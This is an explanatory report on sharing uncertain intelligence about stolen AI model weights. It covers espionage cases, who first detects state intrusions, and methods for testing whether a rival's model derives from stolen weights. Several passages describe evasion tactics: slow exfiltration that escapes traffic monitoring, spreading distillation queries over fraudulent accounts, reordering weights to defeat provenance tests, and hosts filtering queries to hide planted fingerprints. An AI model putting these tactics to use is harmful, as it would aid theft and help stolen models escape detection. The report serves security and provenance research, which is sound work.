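# Sharing uncertain intelligence about suspected theft of AI model weights between governments and AI developers

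## Stolen model weights and who might know about them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. A large model has billions of them, stored as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of its owner's systems. If the stolen weights belong to a model among the most capable of its time, the theft may matter as much to a government as to the company that trained the model, because the model could help whoever holds it with cyberattacks or weapons research.

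A government and an AI developer may each hold part of the evidence about a suspected theft of model weights. The government may have an intelligence report that a foreign laboratory has the files, but the report may be too weak to prove it and too secret to share widely. The company may have logs that could settle the question but not know about the report. Telling the company could expose a source or start a search for a theft that never happened, while withholding the suspicion could leave a real breach open. Governments and developers therefore have to decide what to tell each other when neither can prove that a theft occurred.

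### What a copy gives a thief, and what it leaves out

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, explains why the weights in particular should be protected. Training a leading model takes data, computing power and accumulated technical improvements, and the weights are the product of all three. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs only the computing power for inference, which means running the finished model to get answers, and the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND thought that a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

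RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that price, the amount reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are old estimates for old models, but training a model costs so much more than running it that the comparison would hold even if the estimates were well off. A thief also escapes the developer's supervision, because a developer can refuse requests and close accounts when it serves a model through its own interface, but not when a copy runs in someone else's data centre.

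However, a stolen copy does not come with the chips needed to run it or the staff who know how the model was made and what to try next. Half a cent per thousand tokens is cheap only for someone who already has the hardware, and serving millions of users takes a great deal of it. The copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft while the developer trains a successor. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reports that for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which suggests how fast a copy becomes outdated. If that rate held, a competent laboratory could train an equally good model two years after the theft with an eighth of the original computing power. A thief can train the copy further to keep up, but that also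 requires chips and skilled people.

A laboratory that wants to use stolen weights has to load them onto many chips and let some of its staff work with them. A foreign intelligence service can try to detect this by watching the chips and the staff.

### Copying weights, distilling a model, stealing know-how

Copying weights requires access to the developer's systems, either from outside or through someone who works there. As urgent measures, RAND advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, harden the interfaces through which staff and software use the weights, and set up programmes against insider threats. RAND also defines five security levels, matched to five levels of attacker capability. At the third level, for example, staff use a model through interfaces hardened against copying out the full weights. In 2024, RAND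 judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which RAND expected to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. Over a fast connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy out one terabyte in a little over two hours, but a monitoring system ought to catch the spike in traffic. At one megabyte per second, the same terabyte takes more than eleven days and is much easier to miss among ordinary traffic. Finding such a slow theft afterwards depends on how long the company keeps its logs.

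In distillation, an imitator sends a target model a great many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This requires no break-in and reproduces much of the target's behaviour without obtaining its weights. The developer can look for signs of distillation in patterns of customer traffic. @IT's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026), a Japanese article on Google's research into hackers, describes one campaign against Google's models that used more than 100 million prompts. The operators of such campaigns spread their questions over thousands of credentials and fraudulent accounts, and route them through intermediary servers to hide their origin. In 2026, the White House and large American AI companies accused Chinese firms of distillation, which is a different charge from stealing weights.

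Research know-how is the hardest of these assets to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insight" for the techniques and design knowledge that make a model better or cheaper. It is found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and is compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They identify 44 routes by which it can leak. The experts they consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers of every capacity. Their main remedy is to divide knowledge up so that few people hold all of it. At the highest of their own five levels, this means isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel. A company may need government help with some of these measures.

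Theft of weights, distillation and theft of know-how overlap somewhat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them, and a rival with enough stolen know-how could train a similar model without the original files. But the distinction matters for anyone who receives a vague report that a laboratory "has" a competitor's model, because the competitor would check different records in each case. It would search its storage and network logs for signs of stolen weights and its customer accounts for signs of distillation, but it might have no log to search for stolen know-how.

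### The public record of spying on AI developers

Former American officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that foreign spies are targeting AI companies and that American counterintelligence has fallen behind. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official under George W. Bush, who said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier developers. The witnesses had relevant experience, but in the article's account they offered a judgement about motive and intent and named no case of stolen weights.

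The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, has gone furthest in court. According to trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the copied material. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and set up another.

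In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria found insufficient evidence of this and threw out all seven of those counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to twelve months less a day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026).

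The prosecutors could prove the theft in court but not its link to a state, even though they had the files, the account and Ding's pitches to investors. They also had his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China to match international computing infrastructure. But that application dates from late 2023, and the judge's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026), depended on what Ding knew or intended during the months of copying. An intelligence report that a foreign government is behind a theft may well rest on far less evidence.

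Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications and has not yet been tried. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. According to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (CBS News, 2026), the criminal complaint alleges that he had used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms and the locations of leadership meetings, and that security staff later found a similar recorder in his bag. OpenAI said at the time that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights, source code or customer data.

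The suspicion of espionage grew and then shrank within six weeks. In October prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project. They left open whether he had acted for private gain, to help a foreign government, or both, according to The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November they said they were not aware of any evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse then ordered his release on bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", as The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports. But at the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret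 material on his computer. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, but his lawyers want to postpone it.

On 8 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's unit for tracking hackers, published an edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026), the unit found that both state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of the year. A Chinese state group that Google labels UNC6508 sought AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. The thieves who did take proprietary models were extortionists. In a case that @IT recounts, they stole a healthcare organisation's own AI model and drug research and threatened to publish both.

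None of these court cases, statements and threat reports confirms that a state has stolen a leading developer's weights. The nearest precedents are leaks. RAND counted one leak by 2024, or two on a looser reading, of a model that was among the best of its day and could not be recalled afterwards. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of a confirmed state theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a government that learned of one from a secret source would have good reason to stay silent, and a developer might never find out. But that silence isn't a sign that thefts have happened either.

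### Who sees what

A developer has the best view of its own systems. It can see who opened which files, how much data left the network and when, who entered the building, and what its employees did on company machines. The Ding case shows the limits of that view. Prosecutors said the copying went on for about a year, into an account on Google's own cloud service. They also alleged that an intern used Ding's identification card while Ding was promoting his company in China, so that he would seem to be at his desk. In that case, the badge records would have been misleading even though they were complete.

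OpenAI's investigation went faster, with some luck. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the conference room had no security camera when someone installed the recorder, but cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times that month. OpenAI says that it used its own models to trace the device. Its early assurance about weights still had to be provisional, because a company can report only what it has found in its own records. The prosecutor's later remark about trade-secret material came from a search of the suspect's devices, which the police can seize and an employer generally can't. That remark does not contradict OpenAI's assurance, since trade secrets need not be weights or source code.

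Cloud providers and security firms see many networks at once, so Google's analysts can follow a group like UNC6508 from one research institution to the next and recognise the same tools at each, while any single victim would see only one odd intrusion. Such a firm might notice a hostile group inside a developer's supplier before the developer does. But these firms cannot see networks where they have neither customers nor sensors, which presumably include those of a foreign laboratory that has received stolen files.

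An intelligence agency may hear of a copied model by recruiting someone at the laboratory that has it or intercepting messages among that laboratory's engineers, without knowing how the copy got out. The agency usually lacks the developer's information. It has no standing access to a private company's logs, and its analysts may not know an unreleased model's internal name or how to distinguish it from related models. Cilluffo made a related point to the House committee when he said of the keys to valuable secrets that "it's not going to be in government alone".

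Combining what the agency and the company know requires some detail from each. The company can narrow its search if the agency can supply an approximate date and the name of a model. If the agency can say only that someone has the weights, the company has to search everything, as far back as its logs go.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. An intelligence agency has a new source with some access to a foreign AI laboratory, but it has not been able to establish whether the source is reliable. The source says the laboratory is running a copy of an unreleased model that belongs to Developer A, a frontier developer in the agency's country. Nobody else has reported anything similar.

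Developer A keeps its logs for a limited time. The surviving logs show no obvious mass transfer, but a slow one could have happened before they begin. Months later, the laboratory releases a model that resembles A's.

The source may be right, but may also have misheard, repeated a rumour that the laboratory's staff spread to flatter themselves, or invented the story for money. If the resemblance is real, it could come from copied weights, from know-how that a departing employee took, or from both laboratories following the same published research. Distillation is a less likely explanation because Developer A's model is unreleased and has no public interface to query, although the laboratory could have distilled an earlier, similar model of A's. The agency knows what the source said but cannot see A's logs, and A has no particular reason to search them until the resemblance appears, by which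 time more of them may have expired.

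## Who notices a state intrusion first

In the invented case, the agency hears of a possible theft before the company does. How typical that is depends on what counts as noticing. First detection is when someone sees a sign of an intrusion, such as an odd login, even if they can't yet tell what it means. Confirmation is when investigators establish that an intruder got in. Attribution is a judgement about who the intruder was, and notification is telling a victim about a known or suspected break-in. Different organisations may do each of these, sometimes months apart.

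In 2023, a Chinese espionage group read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, gives most of the dates below. Security analysts at the State Department spotted anomalies in their mail system on 15 June and contacted Microsoft the next day. By 19 June they had confirmed the intrusion with help from Microsoft, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. Microsoft attributed the intrusion to a group it calls Storm-0558 after recognising some of the group's servers. On 23 June, Microsoft notified the Commerce Department, another victim.

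### How often outsiders tell the victim

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, publishes yearly statistics on the break-ins it investigates for clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) shows that in 2025, 52% of victims found the first evidence themselves, 34% heard from an outside organisation, and 14% heard from the attackers, typically through a ransom note. The outside organisations include police forces, national cyber emergency teams and security companies, so governments were the first to tell at most about a third of the victims in the sample.

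The longer edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), also covers dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects it. The median was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. It was 9 days when victims found the intruder themselves, 26 when an outside organisation told them and 7 when the attacker told them. The figure for outside organisations may be higher only because they are left with the intrusions that victims miss. Victims have become much better at finding intruders. In 2011, 94% of them learned of the break-in from someone else, attackers included, compared with 48% in 2025.

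Mandiant's median dwell time of 122 days for espionage covers only intrusions that someone found, so it leaves out the most successful spies. If the best-hidden intrusions also last the longest, the true median is higher. The sample is also limited to cases that clients bring to Mandiant, and a company that quietly finds and removes an intruder may never contact Mandiant.

State espionage is also a small part of the sample. Of the hacking groups that Mandiant encountered in 2025, 16% were espionage groups and 41% were seeking money. Leaving out ransomware barely changes who finds the intruder. Victims found 53% of the remaining intrusions themselves, and outside organisations reported 37%. But those intrusions still include fraud and other extortion as well as espionage, so the figures are a weak guide to how a developer would learn that a state had stolen its weights.

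Late detection also makes confirmation harder. Mandiant found that intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed hidden for 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. Such intruders often hide on routers and similar devices, which have little storage and can't run ordinary security software. These devices often leave investigators with few traces to confirm that an attacker was there, according to *M-Trends 2026*, a blog post by a Mandiant vice president (Kutscher, 2026).

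### Three intrusions and their first detectors

In late 2020 the security firm FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, discovered that hackers had broken into its network and stolen the tools it used to test clients' defences. Its investigators traced the break-in to a tampered update of Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. FireEye disclosed the breach on 8 December, told SolarWinds about the update on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

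The hackers had been distributing tampered updates since March, and up to 18,000 customers had installed one. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Several federal departments were among the victims, but a private firm exposed the campaign while investigating its own losses, about nine months after it began. According to press reports in 2023, the Justice Department had noticed in May 2020 that a server running Orion was sending odd traffic, but investigators did not recognise what they had found.

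Storm-0558 had been reading mail since at least 15 May 2023. The State Department noticed the intrusion a month later, but Microsoft, which ran the service, had not. The department paid for a premium Microsoft licence that recorded each access to a mailbox, and its analysts had written their own alert rules for those records. The rule that raised the alerts had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated anyway. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had bought the same logging.

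Bringing in other agencies took longer. The State Department told the FBI on 21 June, six days after the first anomalies. Microsoft told the Commerce Department two days later. It at first dated the intrusion there to 21 June, but later found from its logs that the first access was on 6 June. Microsoft also held off contacting CISA because it did not yet know the cause and wanted more certainty before sharing data.

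The State Department had detected only the use of a cryptographic key stolen earlier. On 26 June Microsoft discovered that the hackers were forging tokens, the digital passes that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. They signed the tokens with the stolen key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. The key was intended for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open government and business mailboxes as well.

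Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group might have obtained the key, including that an insider copied it when it was created and that a quantum computer broke the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the group had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it crashes, during an earlier intrusion in 2021. But Microsoft had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted the error to the Board in November but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

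A thief can copy a signing key, like model weights, and leave the original in place. But Storm-0558 had to use the key on Microsoft's own servers, where every forged token could leave a record, and Microsoft could cancel the key once it understood the problem. A developer cannot see stolen weights running on someone else's machines, so if it misses the theft itself, its own logs may never contain any later evidence of it.

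Officials' statements suggest that CISA saw Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies, before the companies did. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, wrote in the agency's *Strengthening America's Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats* that its threat hunters had previously detected the same hackers on government networks. That detection, combined with tips from industry, helped law enforcement obtain copies of servers the hackers had rented. The copies showed how broad the campaign was, and the government could then notify known and suspected victims.

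Easterly said her agency had seen the group "before we understood it was Salt Typhoon", according to Nextgov's *Salt Typhoon breach was first detected on federal networks, CISA head says* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency's hunters had tracked it as a separate campaign under another name and linked activity at two federal bodies. A CISA official told CyberScoop that none of the victims had detected the activity, but described CISA's detection only as one of the first known. Given the tips from industry, a private firm may have seen something earlier.

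Easterly declined to say when CISA first saw the hackers, so nobody outside government can work out how long the telecommunications companies waited to hear about them. Officials said the investigation began in late spring 2024. In December they still did not know the full scope of the intrusion, and the hackers were still inside the networks, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the FBI had contacted people whose calls or texts the hackers had taken, but left the companies to tell the much larger group whose call records the hackers had targeted. As late as August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners issued a joint advisory on overlapping activity, based on investigations in several countries.

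In all three cases, the first known detector found the intrusion in its own network or mailboxes. The US government was first in two of them but, on the public evidence, it found the intrusions by defending its own systems, not by spying on the attackers. That kind of detection would help a developer only if the same group also attacked a government network and someone connected the two attacks.

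### Where signs of stolen weights would appear

The developer's records cover the time before and during the copying. They might show unusual file access, unusual outgoing data, or that someone switched off logging on a machine that stores checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. These signs often have innocent explanations, which the developer is best placed to check because it can ask an employee's manager or look up what a server was supposed to be doing.

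An agency watching the rival would mostly see signs that appear after the theft. It might learn of the theft from recruited sources or intercepted messages, or find the stolen files on a server it has hacked. The one sign it could pick up beforehand is an order from a government or laboratory to a hacking group to get a particular model. Only someone with access to the rival's side could see that order, and a warning at that point could do the most good.

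On their way from the developer's network to the rival's data centre, stolen weights may pass through places that neither the developer nor an intelligence agency can see. Suppose a thief sends the weights in small encrypted pieces to a rented server in the developer's own country and forwards them abroad a month later. The developer sees traffic to a well-known hosting company, which in turn sees a customer storing files it can't read. An intelligence agency may see nothing until the files arrive abroad, and may miss them even then.

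US law is one reason for this gap. It directs the NSA's spying powers at foreign targets abroad, and the government generally needs a court order to target someone inside the country for surveillance. CISA hunts for intruders on federal civilian networks but needs a private company's agreement to search its network. Hackers can exploit these limits by working from rented servers inside the country. Storm-0558 sometimes used servers near its targets, which the Cyber Safety Review Board thought was probably an attempt to blend in with legitimate traffic.

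Investigators can get a copy of such a server through legal process, by making a formal demand to the hosting company, but they first need to know which server to ask about. In the Storm-0558 case, the State Department's detection gave them that lead. By 21 June they had a copy of the hackers' disk, which later helped the department find another compromised account. The Salt Typhoon investigators also needed earlier detections before they could get copies of the rented servers. In both cases, legal process helped establish how far a known intrusion had spread, but it could not have produced the first detection.

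Companies are also limited in what they can tell governments. Only Microsoft could identify most of Storm-0558's victims, but law and contracts restricted what it could tell the government about them without their consent. It gave the FBI a list of affected accounts on 10 July, almost four weeks after the State Department first detected anomalies.

These limits protect people from surveillance by their own government, and the case for keeping them is strong. An AI developer's systems hold private conversations with millions of customers, so standing government access to its traffic would expose far more than the movement of weight files. A developer can partly make up for these limits by voluntarily giving an agency narrow technical records, such as the addresses of servers that received unusual amounts of data. The agency could compare those addresses with servers it already links to foreign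 hackers.

### Do governments usually know first?

Governments spy on the states most likely to steal weights, so they may learn of a theft before the victim does, as has happened with other intrusions. According to Dutch press reports in 2018, the Netherlands' intelligence service hacked into a Russian group's network in 2014, watched the group attack the US State Department and alerted the Americans. In 2015 the FBI began calling the Democratic National Committee about an intrusion that the committee had not noticed. Agencies have good reason to keep such successes secret, so the public record probably understates how often they detect an intrusion before the victim does.

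But there is little public evidence that they *usually* do. In Mandiant's sample, victims discovered the intruder themselves more often than they learned of it from outside organisations and attackers combined. The SolarWinds hackers spent months inside federal departments that had strong reasons to look for them. CISA saw signs of Salt Typhoon early, but did not stop the hackers from breaking into the telecommunications companies because it had not yet understood what it was seeing. Secret successes may reverse this pattern, but an agency that makes this argument is asking developers to rely on cases they can't examine.

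The expectation is more reasonable when the developer misses a theft as it happens, because most later signs appear on the rival's side. But the agency would still need the developer's logs to confirm the theft. At least half of the espionage intrusions in Mandiant's figures had lasted 122 days or more when someone found them. If Developer A keeps its logs for 90 days and the agency's source reports the copy four months after the thief finished, the records of the copying will be gone.

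## Judging whether a rival holds stolen weights

When a developer's logs have expired, most of the remaining evidence has to come from the rival. An agency may have a report from a source, and anyone who can use the rival's model can compare it with the developer's. Both kinds are easy to misread, because people misreport what they hear and models with different histories can be similar. An analyst has to consider how likely each piece of evidence would be if the theft had happened and if it hadn't.

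### Six explanations for a similar model

In June 2026 a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, drew attention for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in agentic capabilities, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks by itself. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes the debate that followed over how quickly China is catching up and whether benchmark scores overstate its progress. Nobody in the article accuses the model's makers of theft. Scores like these are behavioural evidence, meaning evidence from what a model does. All six explanations below predict them, so an investigator needs evidence that only one explanation predicts.

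| Explanation | Evidence that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The rival's weights match the developer's unreleased file, or a copy of that file sits in the rival's storage |
| Distillation | Accounts linked to the rival sent the developer's model huge numbers of questions, and the rival's model gives similar answers from unrelated weights |
| Stolen know-how | The rival uses unpublished techniques, down to odd details, in a model it trained itself |
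| Shared training data | Both models repeat the same rare passages or mistakes, and a public dataset or common supplier has them too |
| Lawful open release | Both sets of weights match those of a third model that anyone may download |
| Independent progress | The rival has early checkpoints from its own training run, and had the chips and time to carry it out |

A rival's progress can have more than one cause. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. Anthropic alone had reported more than 16 million distillation interactions from over 24,000 accounts. But Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers keep up, because it only speeds up or replaces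 some stages of training. She also warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft, since Chinese engineers are innovative.

Training data can also be stolen. Toner describes how hackers took four terabytes of data in spring 2026 from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American developers. A rival's model trained on that data might behave in some of the same ways as the models of Mercor's customers, even if the rival never had access to their weights.

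### Reports from inside the rival

A human source can report what nobody outside the laboratory could see, such as where a model came from or who is allowed to use it. But few employees would know this first-hand, and a source who has only heard about it may report "our model is as good as theirs" as "we have theirs". Some sources also lie, as did an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American analysts relied heavily on his account before the 2003 invasion, and in 2011 he admitted making it up.

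Intercepted messages don't depend on a human source's memory or motives, but the memory and motives of the people who wrote them can still distort what they say. Engineers boast, joke and use shorthand. If one writes that the team is "running A's model", this could mean a stolen copy, a distilled imitation or an ordinary paid account. The agency may also have only part of the conversation.

Access to the rival's network can provide the best evidence, because the agency may find the files themselves. A file name proves little, since a team could name an imitation after the model it imitates. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, would identify an exact copy if the developer supplied the code for its own file, but changing a single weight changes the checksum. The agency would do better to copy some of the weights and have the developer compare them with its own. Part of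 the file may be enough, because one of the methods described below compares one pair of weight tables at a time.

A rival can plant false evidence through any of these channels. It might give a suspected informer a false story to see whether the foreign government reacts, or leave a misleading file on a server it knows hackers have entered. A planted story about stolen weights could also lead a competitor's security staff to conduct a long, expensive search.

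Several reports can share one origin. Suppose an engineer boasts at dinner that his laboratory has A's model. One guest tells the agency, another tells an allied country's service, which passes the report on, and the engineer's colleague repeats the boast in a message that the agency intercepts. The agency has three reports, but all three repeat the engineer's claim. Allied services often hide their sources from each other, so analysts may not notice the overlap unless they ask how each source heard the claim.

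### Comparing the weights themselves

Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training it. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights, even if they are trained on the same data. A copy starts with the original's weights, and further training usually leaves much of their pattern in place.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether two models' weights are related. The test compares the hidden units, the small computing elements that make up a layer, in the same layer of both models. It matches each unit in one model to the unit in the other with the most similar weights. If one model is a copy, the first unit matches the first, the second matches the second, and so on, whereas the matches between unrelated models are random. The test then gives a p-value, the probability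 that the units of unrelated models would match up in order this closely by chance.

The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models built to the design of Meta's Llama 2. One of the descendants had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derived from Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. Two companies' models can therefore share weights because both started from the same publicly released model.

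Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it has its own random starting weights. This makes weight comparison the best way to distinguish copying from distillation. Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested this on small models in *Training Leaves Traces*, and their score perfectly separated fine-tuned, trimmed or compressed copies from independent or distilled models. Such tests can also work when models share training data. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that a model's random starting weights bias it toward certain words, and that this bias persists through training. They used it to distinguish two models that differed only in their random starting weights.

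A thief can disguise a copy by reordering a layer's hidden units and adjusting the connections to match, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but defeats the simple pairing test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first realigns the units by how they respond to inputs. This test does not give exact p-values, but its values were near zero for every related pair they tried, including models in which they had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also gave the expected results for 141 unrelated pairs.

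Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start with the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token. They look for a reordering or rotation that lines up one model's table with the other's, and calculate how unlikely such a good fit would be by chance. They compared their method with older ones on LeaFBench, a benchmark of models with known origins, with each method set to raise a false alarm on at most 1% of unrelated pairs. Their method caught every derived model, while three older weight-based methods caught 99.2%, 94.3% and 63.4%. They acknowledge that some combinations of disguises might still escape their method, but say that almost no real-world model uses the more elaborate ones. Because the benchmark is built from such models, it is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a state laboratory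 that expects an investigation.

An accuser can also rig some tests. HuRef, the method that scored 94.3%, computes a model's fingerprint from its weights and a chosen input. *SELF* (2025) shows that searching for the right input can make the fingerprint of Qwen1.5-7B, an Alibaba model, closely resemble that of the unrelated Llama 2. A developer who wants others to believe its result should therefore fix the inputs and the threshold before it looks at the rival's model.

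All these methods need the rival's weights. Anyone can run the comparison if the rival publishes them, but otherwise only an agency with access to its network could supply them. Carlos Perez, a security analyst, told The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, that China operates models that are not publicly available, which limits what outsiders can learn about them.

A weight comparison that finds no relation between a rival's published model and the victim's does not rule out theft. The rival could keep the stolen weights private, use the stolen model to generate training data, and release only a new model, with unrelated weights, trained on that data. Signs of distillation might then be evidence of theft if the victim's model had no public interface. But they would have to point to that particular model and not to an older, public one by the same developer, which probably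 gives similar answers.

It is hard to tell which teacher model a suspect model was distilled from. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that the probability the suspect assigns to a teacher's answers is unreliable evidence on its own. The paper instead tests whether the suspect assigns those answers a higher probability than an earlier-generation model does. This method requires the suspect's probability for each token, which many commercial services don't show.

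### Planting a fingerprint in advance

A developer can prepare for theft by training its model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a rival's model later gives the same answer, it probably contains the developer's weights. A rival that only trained its model on the outputs of the developer's model is unlikely to have copied the answer if it never asked the question. The result is less conclusive if someone could have leaked the question and answer, or if a thief took training data that included them.

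Planting fingerprints works well in the laboratory. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports a 99.0% success rate on a model with half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly checked whether fingerprints survive ordinary changes, such as light fine-tuning or a different system prompt, and have not systematically tested fingerprints against a host who is trying to hide the model's origin. Such a host could refuse strange questions or filter strange answers. The developer also has to plant the fingerprint before the theft, and the rival has to let someone question the model.

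### Testing the answers alone

If the rival's weights are secret and nobody planted a fingerprint in the original model, investigators can only compare the two models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives the suspect model and its supposed parent the same random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token. The suspect is then compared with several unrelated control models in the same way. If it agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, the test classifies it as a descendant.

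Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. It found 80–90% of the actual descendants, and 90–95% of the models it identified as descendants were correctly identified. The 90–95% figure depends on how common descendants are in the sample. People routinely build new models on public ones but presumably steal frontier weights very rarely, so a search for stolen weights would produce a larger share of false alarms. Nikolić and colleagues warn that shared training data can cause false alarms and that heavy retraining can hide a descendant. They did not test their method against anyone trying to evade it.

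*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether misspelling a question shifts two models' answers in the same direction. The method takes four questions, makes four misspelt versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters, and collects ten answers to every original and misspelt version, or 200 per model. On LeaFBench, it caught 40.3% of derived models at a 1% false-alarm rate, more than the other output-only methods compared. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that such methods do worse than weight comparisons because answers vary from one attempt to the next, while weights are stable.

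A developer has one advantage over outsiders because it knows the order in which its model saw its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) describes a test that uses this order, based on the fact that language models remember recent training examples slightly better than older ones. Developers usually shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model should not assign higher probability to the later examples. If a suspect model does, its origin is somehow connected to the developer's training run.

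The test gave a p-value of at most about one in a hundred million for all but six of over 40 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 12 billion weights. The three models that most clearly escaped the test had also lost much of their quality in fine-tuning. Further training weakened the signal but did not erase it. A model trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens still gave a p-value below one in ten thousand, but the test needed 256 million tokens of queries, and a rival might notice and block that much traffic.

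This method works best when the rival's service reveals token probabilities, but Kuditipudi and colleagues also got low p-values from text replies to prompts they chose. The method is much harder to use on text the rival has published, where the developer can't choose the prompts. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens even for an unaltered copy. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer must first retrain several copies of its own model on the last part of its data in a different order. The method tests for any dependence on the developer's training run, so it might also flag a distilled model, which is not strictly independent of that run. The experiments used only descendants that had inherited weights, so they don't show how distilled models would score.

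Results from models of this size may not carry over to frontier models, which are far larger and go through much more training after the first stage. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that independently trained models that learned from similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Frontier developers train on much of the same public text, so similar answers alone are weak evidence of theft.

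### When a model gives the wrong name

Chatbots sometimes claim that another company made them, and users often take this as a confession. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five of those 11 named OpenAI, including one from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese.

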